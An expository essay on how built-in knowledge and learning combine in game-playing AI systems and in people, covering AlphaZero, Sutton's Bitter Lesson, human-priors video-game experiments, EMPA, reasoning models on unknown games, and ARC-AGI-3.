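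In some ways, he adds, AlphaZero has more specific built-in knowledge than people do. Nobody is born knowing the rules of Go or the size of its board. People learn the rules of a new game quickly and can play on a different board, whereas programmers had to enter the rules for AlphaZero and train it separately for each game.

DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games was closer to a blank slate than AlphaZero, since it received only the screen, the score and the joystick moves, and had no tree search. Marcus suspects that DeepMind tried this system on Go and that it failed, but he has no evidence. He concludes that AlphaZero shows the value of building in the right things.

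The published design shows that AlphaZero had a great deal built in. Showing that it needed those particular things is harder, and Marcus acknowledges that this part of the argument is weaker. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, the network had a rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it, so search clearly helped during play. But Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind (2024) trained a transformer, which has no convolution, to play chess without any tree search, and it reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people. It had learned from Stockfish's evaluations of millions of positions. Stockfish produces these evaluations by searching, so the training data still depended on search.

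AlphaZero dropped AlphaGo Zero's built-in assumption that a Go position keeps its meaning when rotated or reflected. AlphaGo Zero had used this to turn each training position into eight. AlphaZero did not, because chess lacks these symmetries, yet at Go it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. AlphaZero had also trained on about four times as many games, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it fits the idea that a learner can replace a built-in assumption with more experience.

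### What later systems removed

MuZero, which DeepMind's Schrittwieser and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2020, does not need the rules for its tree search, unlike AlphaZero. One part of its network turns the current position into a list of numbers. Another part takes those numbers and a proposed move, and predicts the numbers for the next position and any immediate reward. A third part produces move probabilities and a value, as in AlphaZero. The tree search runs entirely on these predicted numbers. The network is trained to make the numbers useful for predicting rewards, results and the search's choices, so they don't have to reproduce the board.

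MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and set a new record on a collection of 57 Atari games. This answers part of Marcus's objection, because the same method worked for both board games and video games and learned how each one works. But MuZero still had a convolutional network and a built-in tree search. A conventional program also enforced the rules of the real game and gave MuZero the legal moves in the current position.

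More recent work has replaced part of the human-designed learning rule with a learned one. In AlphaZero, people decided that the network should predict the final result and imitate the search. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) left such decisions to a second network. While many game-playing systems trained, the second network took in their outputs and rewards and produced the targets used to update their weights. Gradient descent then adjusted the second network so that its targets led to higher rewards. Some of the game-playing systems' outputs had no meaning assigned in advance, so their use could also be learned.

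The resulting rule outperformed MuZero on the Atari collection and worked well on games not used to discover it. The researchers still chose the architecture, the kinds of output, the training games and gradient descent. A new system that uses this rule doesn't start from nothing, because the rule carries over what the second network learned from earlier games.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from game-playing programs. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that can use more computation have worked best by a large margin. Researchers who build in what they know about a problem make progress at first, but their approach later plateaus and is overtaken by a method based on search and learning. Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer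 vision.

Sutton attributes the 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov to massive search, but IBM's winning program, Deep Blue, also relied on an evaluation function that human experts had designed. Stockfish kept its specialised chess search when it adopted a neural network for its evaluations in 2020.

Sutton has since made clear that he does not object to prior knowledge in principle. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview by Patel, he said that researchers could start from human knowledge and then add methods that scale, but that in practice this had always turned out badly, perhaps because they become attached to the knowledge. He also called the bitter lesson an observation about one period of history that need not apply to the next 70 years. In 2026 he left the company Keen to found Oak Lab, which aims to build an AI that learns in real time (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves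 Carmack to start his own AI lab*). In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a Sequoia Capital podcast about the lab, he said that AlphaZero had made him feel vindicated, but also that "there's nothing wrong with prior knowledge".

Sutton's own proposed agent has a good deal built in. According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he wants an agent whose design contains nothing specific to the world, though he expects future textbooks to allow some "good domain knowledge". Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes his proposed design, which has a learned model of the world, planning, a separate step size for every weight, and a fixed procedure for forming new abstractions. In Marcus's terms, the agent has almost no innate knowledge (k) but a large set of innate algorithms (a).

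Sutton and Marcus disagree less about AlphaZero than their conclusions suggest. Marcus counts tree search as innate machinery, and Sutton includes search among the two general methods that designers should build in. Neither thinks a learner can work without such machinery. Sutton also accepts that modern vision systems use convolution, which builds in a symmetry, although he lists symmetries in the same essay among the things designers should leave out.

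In the 2025 interview, Sutton even attributed good generalisation to researchers, who adjust their systems until they find a design that generalises. "Gradient descent will not make you generalize well," he said. The experiments with small image sets contradict the strong form of this claim, because gradient descent found better solutions than random sampling from the same networks. But Sutton's point about researchers is close to Marcus's view that human knowledge enters through the design.

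Marcus and Sutton disagree mainly about concepts. Marcus proposes that AI systems may need built-in representations of objects, causality, places and paths, partly because infants seem to have some of them. Sutton thinks the world is too complex for any such list, and that designers should build in only the methods for discovering concepts. The chess concepts AlphaZero learned support Sutton's view within a game that has exact rules and is easy to replay. Marcus replies that this success may not extend far beyond such games. A young ibex on a cliff, for example, can't learn by repeatedly falling, because a fall could kill it.

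Sutton expects future machines to have another way to avoid repeating this learning. In the podcast, he suggested copying a trained robot's knowledge into the next one, which would continue learning from there. The new robot would start with a great deal of prior knowledge that no programmer had written. Marcus similarly describes evolution as a way of producing built-in knowledge rather than an alternative to it.

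## People playing a video game stripped of familiar cues

People also solve problems by trial and error, but they rarely need many attempts. Psychologists have studied why for more than a century. In 2018, researchers in Berkeley measured how much familiar cues contribute by removing them from a video game and timing how long people took to finish it.

### Cats, chimpanzees and chance discoveries

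In experiments described in *Animal Intelligence* (1911), the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that opened when the cat pulled a loop of string or pressed a lever. Most cats squeezed, clawed and bit at everything until they happened to open the door. In one box, a young cat took 160 seconds to escape the first time, between 15 and 90 seconds on each of the next seven trials, and 7 seconds on the 24th. Thorndike concluded that the pleasure of escaping gradually "stamped in" the successful movement, while the useless ones died out. Reinforcement learning similarly strengthens actions that lead to reward.

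However, Thorndike thought that heredity determined most of what a cat tried in its first box, and that experience mattered more later. Cats that had escaped from six or eight boxes clawed more at loose objects and spent less time squeezing into gaps, so they learned to escape similar boxes faster.

The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler believed that apes could do better than this. *The Mentality of Apes* describes a chimpanzee called Sultan, who had two hollow bamboo sticks, each too short to reach some fruit outside his cage. For over an hour Sultan tried methods that failed, such as pushing one stick towards the fruit with the other. Köhler put a finger into the open end of one stick as a hint, but this did not help. A few minutes after Köhler stopped the experiment, Sultan was playing with the sticks and happened to hold them in a straight line. He pushed the thinner one into the thicker one,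 ran to the bars and began pulling in a banana.

Textbooks often use this story to contrast insight with trial and error. Windholz and Lamal argue in *Köhler's insight revisited* that such accounts make insight look better established than it is. Sultan seems to have made the double stick by accident, though he immediately knew how to use it. Earlier play may also have helped, since Köhler's chimpanzees were always poking sticks into holes. Marin Manrique (2013) cites a 1945 experiment in which chimpanzees that had explored an object in free play did better on a later problem than those that had not.

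*Insight in the Pigeon* (Epstein, 1984) used another of Köhler's problems to test the role of experience. The animal has to push a box under a target and climb on it, and pigeons normally do neither. Birds that had learned the two skills separately could combine them to solve the problem.

### Search narrowed by rules of thumb

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, described human thinking as a search through possible situations. In *Human Problem Solving* (1971), they argue that people use rules of thumb, or heuristics, to skip nearly all of these situations.

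One of their examples is the sum DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. There are 9! = 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits. Trying them all at five a minute would take 50 days nonstop, yet many people find the answer within ten minutes. They start with the column that leaves the fewest options. On the far right, 5 + 5 = 10, so T is 0 and 1 carries over. In another column, O + E has to end in O, so E must be 0 or 9, and since T is already 0, E is 9. Each such step eliminates thousands of assignments.

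Without a good heuristic, people can search very little. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With three pegs and five discs there are only 243 arrangements, but Simon and Newell report that most people find the puzzle very difficult.

Means-ends analysis is a heuristic that works for many different problems. VanLehn (1988), in *Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition*, describes it roughly as follows:

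1. Compare the current situation with the goal.
2. Choose an action that would reduce the difference.
3. If something prevents that action, make removing the obstacle the new goal and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise, take the action and start again.

VanLehn uses it to explain how a nine-year-old girl solved a puzzle about three men who want to cross a river. Large weighs 200 pounds, Medium 120 and Small 80, and their boat can carry only 200 pounds. The girl first sent Medium and Small across together. She then wanted to send Large, but the boat was on the far bank, so her new goal was to get it back. Small sailed it back and Large crossed alone. Small was now on the starting bank without a boat, so Medium came back for him and they crossed together. She solved the puzzle in about two minutes without undoing a move.

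The girl also used knowledge that was not in the instructions, such as that the men could not just swim across. A 60-year-old man who heard the same puzzle treated it as an arithmetic problem. Together the men weighed 400 pounds and the boat could carry 200, so he answered two trips. When VanLehn asked how the boat got back after the first trip, the man suggested a system of ropes. What people already know affects which actions they consider, as well as which they try first.

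Simon and Newell said they had only fragmentary answers to how people form this initial picture of a problem. They thought the instructions played a central role. In a video game without instructions, players have to work out what they can do and what the goal is.

### The platform game

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) designed such a game. The player uses the arrow keys to move a small figure along platforms and up ladders. To win, the player has to fetch a key and take it to a door. The game restarts if the figure touches a pink enemy, jumps on spikes or falls off the lowest platform.

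The researchers then changed the game's appearance while keeping the layout, the rules and the shortest route to the door the same. They also made one version that changed how the player climbs ladders, one that changed which way each arrow key moves the figure, and one that turned the whole picture 90 degrees, so that things fell sideways. They recruited a different group of 120 people for each version through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. The players were told only to use the arrow keys and finish as quickly as possible, within 30 minutes, and they received a dollar if they succeeded.

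The table gives averages. "States" are the different game situations that a player passed through, which measures how widely they had to explore.

| Version | What the player saw or had to do | Minutes | Deaths | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary pictures of keys, doors, spikes and ladders | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Changed ladders | Ladders looked normal, but climbing them required alternating left and right | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
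| Masked meanings | Plain coloured blocks replaced the objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Masked affordances | Patterns filled the empty space, so it looked like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Reversed meanings | Dangers looked like coins and ice cream, the key and door like spikes and enemies, and ladders like fire | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Masked similarity | As with masked affordances, but every platform and ladder also looked different | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
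| Hidden objects | As with masked meanings, but coloured blocks covered every space on the platforms and most were decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| Everything masked | No visual cues to objects, meanings, affordances or similarity | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

An affordance is an action that something makes possible, such as standing on a platform or climbing a ladder. Sideways gravity and reversed arrow keys each raised the average time to about three minutes.

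The cues helped players decide where to go. In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. After getting the key, players also spent a larger share of their total time reaching the door, because they could no longer recognize the two objects as a key and a door.

Dubey and colleagues also measured how long players took to first reach each height on the screen, because the door was at the top. When only affordances were masked, players were slow until they worked out which patterns they could stand on or climb, and then they progressed quickly. When every platform looked different, what they learned about one didn't help them with the next, and they were still exploring slowly near the end.

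With everything masked, the players' paths looked almost random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay to $2.25. Those who finished took 20 minutes on average, which probably understates how hard the game was because it leaves out those who gave up. Hiding objects and their meanings had added 5.9 minutes to the original time, and masking affordances and similarity had added 5.8. If these effects simply added up, the average would have been 13.5 minutes rather than 20. Players can probably compensate for some missing cues by relying on others, as long as some are left.

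### Which knowledge matters most

Dubey and colleagues rank four kinds of knowledge by how badly people did without them. The most important was the idea that distinct objects are worth exploring, followed by the expectation that things that look alike behave alike. Meanings and affordances came next, with no significant difference between them. They put a fifth kind, knowledge of how to handle particular objects, last because a player has to recognise an object before using it.

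This ranking compares total times, but some versions removed more than one cue. Hiding objects also hides their meanings, because players who can't tell the key from the decoys can't recognise it as a key. The version without similarity cues also lacked affordances. Comparing each version with the one it was built on gives a different result.

| Cue removed | Minutes before | Minutes after | Increase in minutes | Ratio |
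|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings | 1.8 | 4.3 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Affordances | 1.8 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Objects, with meanings already masked | 4.3 | 7.7 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Similarity, with affordances already masked | 4.7 | 7.6 | 2.9 | 1.6 |

Knowledge of objects still matters most when measured by the extra minutes, but the four kinds of knowledge are close together. Meanings and affordances matter more than objects and similarity when measured by the ratio. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that people use all four, but only weak evidence for their order of importance, which may also depend on the game. For example, a player who recognises a ladder on sight has little need to notice that it looks like the last one.

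Dubey and colleagues point out that infants acquire this knowledge in a similar order. At two months, they expect objects to move as connected wholes. They begin to group things by similarity at three to five months, and recognise individual objects quickly and accurately at 18 to 24 months. At about 18 months, they can tell a step they can walk down from a cliff. The match is suggestive, but it depends on the ranking being reliable.

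The similarity in order also doesn't show that any of this knowledge is innate. The players were adults with years of experience, and nobody is born knowing what a key does. Many had probably played other platform games, in which moving up or to the right usually means progress. Experiments on newborn animals are better suited to separating innate from learned knowledge.

### A machine on the same small game

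Learning programs of the time could not solve the full game, so Dubey and colleagues made a much smaller one in which a robot has to reach a princess. One group of 40 people played the ordinary version, and another group of 40 played a version whose textures hid what objects were and what could be done with them. Neither group had instructions. The researchers compared both groups with a reinforcement learning program that was rewarded only for finishing.

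The reward was so rare that a standard program did not come close to solving the game in 10 million steps. The researchers therefore used a program with built-in curiosity, which rewards itself when an action has a result it did not predict.

| Player | Actions, ordinary version | Actions, cues hidden |
|---|---|---|
| People | about 3,000 | about 6,500 |
| Curiosity-driven program | about 4 million | about 4 million |

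People finished the ordinary version in just under a minute, so their 3,000 actions work out to at least 50 a second. These cannot all be separate key presses, so the total probably includes every moment at which the game registered an input. At 50 a second, 4 million actions would take about 22 hours.

The program did equally well with and without the cues, as expected, since it had never seen a ladder or a princess. But the cues explain only a small part of its disadvantage. It needed about 1,300 times as many actions as people did in the ordinary version, and about 600 times as many with the cues hidden. In the large game, masking everything made people 11 times slower. If masking everything slowed them as much in the small game, they would need about 33,000 actions, less than a hundredth of the program's total.

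Part of the remaining difference must come from knowledge that players could still use after the textures changed. They still knew that arrow keys move a figure, that things fall and that games have goals. They may also have been better at remembering what they had tried and planning what to do next. The experiment cannot separate these advantages in learning from the effect of prior knowledge.

The figure of 4 million is also from 2018, and researchers have since developed other forms of curiosity. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, which compares artificial learners with children and adults playing without a set goal, includes two of them. One gives a program a large reward for moving from familiar into unfamiliar territory, and the other rewards it for reaching as wide a variety of states as possible. Current AI systems can also start an unknown game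 with knowledge from pretraining, which the 2018 program did not have.

### Harder to understand or harder to see?

Dubey and colleagues conclude that people did worse on the altered games because they could not use their prior knowledge, not because the picture was more complex. To check whether the altered screens were also harder to see, they had the curiosity-driven program play further versions of the small game. Masking meanings, objects or affordances made no significant difference to the program's performance.

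This check could have missed moderate differences between versions, because the researchers averaged five successful runs for each and left out runs that failed. Clutter that doesn't affect a neural network may also still confuse human players.

The version with reversed meanings is better evidence. Its objects were as easy to see as those in the original game, yet players took more than three times as long. They were also slower than players who saw only plain blocks, so misleading meanings slowed people more than missing ones did. Changing how the ladders worked and reversing the arrow keys also slowed players, although the picture stayed the same.

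The program needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional network, which treats similar patches of an image alike. The program shared at least one assumption with the human players, although the researchers describe such programs as starting "tabula rasa".

### When prior knowledge misleads

Prior knowledge can also keep people from finding better solutions. Dubey and colleagues made another small game with a robot and a princess, but hid additional rewards in the empty space around them. All 30 human players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. The assumption that had made people so fast in the earlier game led them to miss the hidden rewards in this one.

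No one seems to have published a repeat of the main experiment with people, but *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) applied the experiment's method to a machine with prior knowledge. In this system, a reinforcement learning program stores its past experience and trains on it repeatedly. A vision-language model, pretrained on images and text, scores pictures of the stored episodes to identify those worth more practice, such as episodes in which the player picks up a key.

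The experimenters altered only the pictures that the vision-language model saw. The game and the view of it available to the program the model advised stayed the same, so any difference in results must have come from the advice. The program learned fastest, and almost always succeeded in the end, when the model saw normal pictures. It learned more slowly and succeeded less often when keys looked like lava and doors like boxes, or when abstract patterns replaced all the objects. The model gave better advice when objects had their familiar appearance, which also helped the human players.

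## People, reinforcement learners and language models on the same unknown games

People who played the masked platform game could not rely on familiar pictures, but they still knew in general how games work. In two later studies, people and machines played the same unfamiliar games, made of plain coloured squares. The studies compared machines that started with very different kinds of knowledge.

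### The games and the learners

Researchers write these games in the Video Game Description Language (VGDL), which Tom Schaul designed in 2013. A game description lists the kinds of object, how each kind moves, what happens when two kinds touch, and how the player wins or loses. In the game Bait, the player has to pick up a key and take it to a door. Holes are deadly, but pushing a box into a hole fills it. The player sees only coloured squares and has to discover these rules by playing. Later levels add new rules, such as that pushing metal into a mould makes the key.

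Thirty-two adults each played six such games while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Each game had nine levels, and each level lasted 60 seconds whether or not the player won. *The neural architecture of theory-based reinforcement learning* (Tomov, Tsividis and colleagues, 2023) reported the original analysis. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared these players with four kinds of machine learner.

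| Learner | What it starts with | How it learns a game |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | Random weights in a convolutional network | Adjusts its weights to predict the reward that follows each action |
| EfficientZero | Random weights and a built-in tree search | Learns to predict the results of its actions, and searches through these predictions |
| EMPA | A hand-written vocabulary of possible rules, a game simulator and a planner | Looks for rules that explain what has happened so far |
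| Reasoning models | Weights from pretraining and from further training on reasoning | Read the record of the game so far, without changing their weights |

A deep Q-network normally takes the action with the highest predicted reward, but early in training it chooses almost every action at random. EfficientZero builds on MuZero, and both learn their own model of each game. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) found that MuZero did poorly when experience was scarce. EfficientZero made three changes to the method and reached superhuman scores on an Atari test that allows only 100,000 steps per game. Botos and colleagues used its successor, from *EfficientZero V2* (2024). Reasoning models are language models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer.

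### How EMPA learns a game

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) designed the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent (EMPA) to start with something like the knowledge that people bring to a new game. Its vocabulary includes terms for objects that chase or flee from others, and for effects such as pushing, destroying and picking up.

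In EMPA, a theory is a complete VGDL description of a game. EMPA compares theories using Bayes' rule, as Mingard and colleagues did with functions. A theory loses probability when something happens that its rules don't explain, or when something they predict doesn't happen. With ten kinds of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible theories, all with the same prior probability.

In the oatmeal example, a learner that gave every rule equal probability learned nothing about the untried bowls. EMPA avoids this because its vocabulary can't express most of the conceivable rules. Suppose a level has ten red squares, each of which could be harmless or deadly. If all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations were equally likely, touching one square would reveal nothing about the other nine. But EMPA's rules apply to whole kinds of object, so it can express only two of these combinations, all harmless or all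 deadly, and touching one square shows which is true. EMPA's inductive bias therefore comes from its vocabulary, even though its prior over theories is uniform.

Because a single contact is so informative, EMPA explores by planning contacts between every two kinds of object it has not yet seen touch. When the figure it controls picks something up, EMPA tests that figure's contacts again, because a door that was shut may open for someone with a key. EMPA also tries to clear each kind of object from the screen where it can, because under the game rules it can represent, a game ends only when every object of some kind is gone.

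To plan, EMPA uses its most probable theory as a simulator:

1. It lists its current goals, which are untested contacts and possible ways to win.
2. It simulates every available action from the current situation.
3. It continues from the most promising simulated situation. Partial progress counts, such as having one diamond fewer to collect or being closer to the next one.
4. It drops situations that contain nothing new compared with those it has already simulated.
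5. When a simulated sequence reaches a goal, it plays that sequence in the real game, and plans again if the game departs from the prediction in a way that matters.

For longer plans, EMPA simulates up to 1,000 situations at first and doubles the limit after repeated failures. It searches a lot, but mostly in simulation, so it needs few moves in the real game.

### EMPA against people and deep networks

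Tsividis and colleagues tested EMPA on 90 games and recruited 300 people, 20 for each game. They told the players which keys to use and asked them to work out the rest. Each player saw a different random assignment of colours. The researchers measured learning efficiency as

(levels won / levels in the game) × (levels won / steps taken)

A player who wins all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps scores 1 × 0.005 = 0.005. A player who wins only two in 250,000 steps scores 0.4 × 0.000008 = 0.0000032, about 1,600 times less.

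EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's in 79 of the 90 games, and higher than people's in about two thirds. The deep Q-network was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22. In Bait, EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 steps, while the network took 250,000 steps to win two and had not won the others after a million. People and EMPA usually touched a deadly object only a handful of times in a whole game, whereas the network did so hundreds or thousands of times before learning to avoid it.

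Much of EMPA's advantage came from how it used its knowledge. When the researchers replaced its planned exploration with random actions, it failed about as many games as the deep Q-network, although it still had the full vocabulary of rules. Removing parts of the planner also made it fail many games. Some games give no reward until the player has done several things in the right order, and random moves almost never produce the whole sequence.

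The comparison favoured EMPA in several ways. Its theories were written in the same language as the games, so the true rules were nearly always among its candidates. The researchers also told it which square it controlled and which squares were walls. The game paused while EMPA planned, for up to 24 hours in total, whereas people played in real time. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work in environments that fit its vocabulary less well.

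People also had some prior knowledge that EMPA lacked, such as that games almost always have only one way to win. Once people had found a way to win, they usually kept using it, while EMPA sometimes kept searching for others because it did not have this knowledge.

### Reasoning models join the comparison

The reasoning models in the 2026 study were not given a hand-written vocabulary of rules. At each step, Botos and colleagues gave the model a text listing the colour and position of every object, the score and anything the player was carrying. The model replied with an action, and its written reasoning stayed in the conversation for later steps. A model had to win each level twice in a row before moving on. The researchers applied the same rule to the human recordings by leaving out the levels a person would not have reached under it.

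To compare speed of learning, they counted the steps each learner took before its first win on a level and pooled the counts from all games. They then measured how far each machine's distribution was from the human one:

D = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx

Here x is the logarithm of the number of steps, F(x) is the share of people's first wins that came within that many steps, and G(x) is the same share for the machine. If a machine always needed ten times as many steps as people, D would be the logarithm of 10, or about 2.3 with natural logarithms. The table's last column converts each distance into a typical factor in this way, assuming the study used natural logarithms, which fit its step counts. The factor can reflect faster or slower learning than people's.

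| Learner | Distance from people | Typical factor |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 3.22 | 25 |
| Deep Q-network | 3.07 | 22 |
| EMPA | 0.49 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, the closest reasoning model | 0.28 | 1.3 |

Careless training is unlikely to explain the deep Q-network's result, because Botos and colleagues corrected seven errors in the code from the 2023 study and tried 256 settings for each game. One of the errors had limited random exploration to two of the six actions. EfficientZero's distance is harder to interpret because it includes three easier practice levels that the researchers added to each game. On Helper, a game about getting food to other characters, EfficientZero's median was 66 steps, compared with 71 for people.

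The distance also excludes levels that a learner never won. People solved 75 percent of their levels, the best reasoning model (DeepSeek V3.2) 65 percent, EMPA 64 percent and the deep Q-network 28 percent. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the closest to people in speed, was not among the top three reasoning models by levels solved, so it solved at most 55 percent. People had a 60-second limit and might have solved more without it, whereas the game waited for the reasoning models.

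These percentages are less certain than they look. The study's per-game table lists DeepSeek V3.2 at 87 percent, people at 76, EMPA at 54 and the deep Q-network at 47. In that table, EMPA solves only 6 percent of the Bait levels, although it won the whole original game in 2021. The reasoning models clearly learned much faster than the deep Q-network, but it is unclear whether the best of them solve more levels than EMPA or people.

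### After the first win

People improved quickly once they had won a level. Their later wins on the same level took a median of 32 steps, close to EMPA's 34. The medians for the reasoning models ranged from 45 to 88. Their written reasoning showed that some repeated the whole winning route, including its detours. For example, a model that had gone to the door, then to the key and back to the door might do the same again, even after writing that it could go straight to the key. Larger Qwen models did this less, and the DeepSeek models hardly did it.

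The language models depended on written reasoning to learn the games. When Botos and colleagues turned it off and left only observations and actions in the conversation, DeepSeek V3.2 went from completing 65 percent of levels to 18 percent. Pretraining gives the models knowledge that could apply to a new game, but they seem to need explicit reasoning to work out which parts apply.

In one run of the game Zelda, DeepSeek V3.2 first had to work out which object it controlled. It chose "up", the dark blue object moved up one square, and the model identified that object as the player. Later the player died on touching an object labelled GOLD. The model wrote that gold might suggest treasure, but that this object was probably an enemy. Even a colour name can create a misleading expectation, much as the disguised objects did in the platform game.

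That run used a minimal prompt, which gave only the possible actions and the format for replies. The main results come from a longer prompt that described how grid games generally work and gave hints for discovering rules. The text also gave exact positions, so the models did not have to interpret a picture. The longer prompt and the exact positions could both make the models look more like people than they would with only the screen and the controls. The rules of the games are also public, so some may have been in the models' pretraining text. Botos and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot control for this.

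### Predicting brain activity

Botos and colleagues also asked whether the models' internal signals could predict the brain activity of 21 of the players. They gave each model the game states a person had seen and recorded its internal signals before it wrote anything. They fitted a weighted sum of these signals to the brain recordings from two thirds of the levels and tested its predictions on the remaining third. The score was the correlation between predicted and measured activity, which is 0 for no relation and 1 for a perfect match.

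The strongest reasoning models reached correlations between 0.07 and 0.10 in visual areas, while the reinforcement learners stayed below 0.015. Even a correlation of 0.10 accounts for only 1 percent of the variation in the signal. But brain recordings are noisy, and studies of people listening to stories have reported similar correlations. Nobody knows how high a perfect model would score on these data, because no two people played the same sequence of moves.

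As a control, the researchers repeated the test with copies of three Qwen models that had the same architecture but random weights. The trained models scored 6.4 to 6.9 times as high as these copies, which did about as well as the trained reinforcement learners. The reasoning models' advantage therefore came from their learned weights.

Botos and colleagues conclude that the match with brain activity concerns how a model represents the current state of the game. It does not show that the models learn or plan as people do, because two systems that both keep track of where the key is can have related signals even if they use the information differently. The models neither planned nor acted during this test, and removing 90 percent of the preceding game history lowered the scores only modestly. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B predicted brain activity best, but another model's learning speed was closer to people's.

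EMPA's low score is weak evidence against the idea that people form theories of a game. The test used only a compressed version of EMPA's theories and left out its exploration and planning. Tomov and colleagues had linked such theories to activity in prefrontal regions of the brain. Botos and colleagues also found that EMPA's theories predicted activity better than the deep Q-network did in 19 of 23 regions.

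### Language models as a source of possible rules

EMPA can consider only rules that its designers gave it a way to express, but a language model can write candidate rules as a program, which a computer can then test against experience. *Twin* (2026) applies this idea to ARC-AGI-3, a set of unknown games scored by how efficiently the player uses actions. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the language model's prior knowledge contributes.

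Their method, Pinductor, is for worlds in which the player sees only a small part at a time, such as a 3 × 3 window onto a larger grid:

1. The language model receives recorded episodes, usually ten, with a description of the task and a template for the code. It writes a program that predicts how the world starts, how actions change it, what the player sees and what earns a reward.
2. A computer runs the program alongside the recordings and scores how closely the predicted views match the real ones.
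3. The language model receives the score and examples of wrong predictions, and writes improved versions.
4. After several rounds, a planner uses one of the best programs to play. Each new episode joins the recordings, and the language model revises the program again.

Planning with only the first proposed program often failed. In a game where the player has to find the gap in a wall of lava, it won 8 percent of episodes, compared with 83 percent for the full Pinductor method. In a game with four connected rooms, it won 5 percent, compared with 80 percent for the full method. DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning system that also learns a world model, won 39 percent of the lava episodes and 91 percent of the four-room episodes. It started from the same ten recordings as Pinductor but then played 1,000 episodes, while Pinductor played three.

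Six and colleagues then shortened the task description in steps. For the lava game, the full version described the wall, the gap, the start and the goal, and explained what changed between episodes. Shorter versions left out the changes and then the layout, until only "10x10 grid with lava" remained. In the last step, they removed the description entirely. The table gives average rewards with and without the description and, for comparison, those of a simple learner that counts what followed each action in the same ten recordings.

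| Game | Full description | No description | Simple counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the goal in one of four corners | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Four rooms | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Cross the lava | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Fetch a key and unlock a door | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

The figures without a description are rough because they come from only nine episodes per game. They suggest that the language model can often use the recordings without being told about the task, but that the description sometimes matters a great deal.

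In a separate test, replacing the meaningful names of games and objects with neutral labels also reduced Pinductor's rewards, but the effect depended on which words changed. In a task where a gripper sorts numbered blocks into a tower, 36 percent of first programs were exactly right. Renaming the classes in the code made no detectable difference. Replacing the task description with a neutral sentence reduced the share to 10 percent, though that figure comes from only ten programs.

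The language model could also work out some meanings from actions and observations alone. Six and colleagues gave it no description, rewards or sign of when an episode had ended. In most runs of the key-and-door game, it identified the numbers for a key, a locked door and an open door. It never identified lava as dangerous, but these records did not show that lava ended the game.

The recordings of the block task also could not show what happens when the gripper pushes against the end of its row. The gripper never did this in the 780 recorded steps, so it might stop there or reappear at the other end. After studying the recordings, the language model correctly programmed the gripper to stop in eight of ten runs. In the other two, its program made the gripper reappear and failed every test episode. Six and colleagues note that the eight correct programs are not evidence of learning from the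 data, since the model's prior may favour a gripper that stops.

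## ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning new games in few actions

Some reasoning models learned the games from the brain-scanner study about as fast as people, but they may have seen the games' public rules in training. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests AI systems, built ARC-AGI-3 to avoid this problem. It has 135 new games, 110 of them private, and scores AI systems by how few actions they need compared with people.

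### Intelligence as efficient learning

The foundation's co-founder, the AI researcher François Chollet, set out the idea behind the test in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system gains new skills, given the knowledge it starts with and the experience it gets. Skill alone is a poor measure on this view, because designers can raise it by giving the system more of either. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing 44 million games, and Deep Blue relied on knowledge that experts had written into it. If two learners start with the same knowledge and reach the same level in a new game, the one that needed less practice is more intelligent.

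A fair comparison therefore has to keep prior knowledge equal. Nobody can remove what people already know, so Chollet designed tests that require only what everyone knows. He took the list from research on core knowledge by Elizabeth Spelke and other developmental psychologists. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, describe it as knowledge that all humans share and that children typically acquire before the age of four. ARC-AGI-3 games may rely on the following:

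- Objects hold together and go on existing, and they can move, collide and hide one another.
- Shapes can be symmetrical, rotated, connected or inside one another.
- Things fall, keep moving and bounce.
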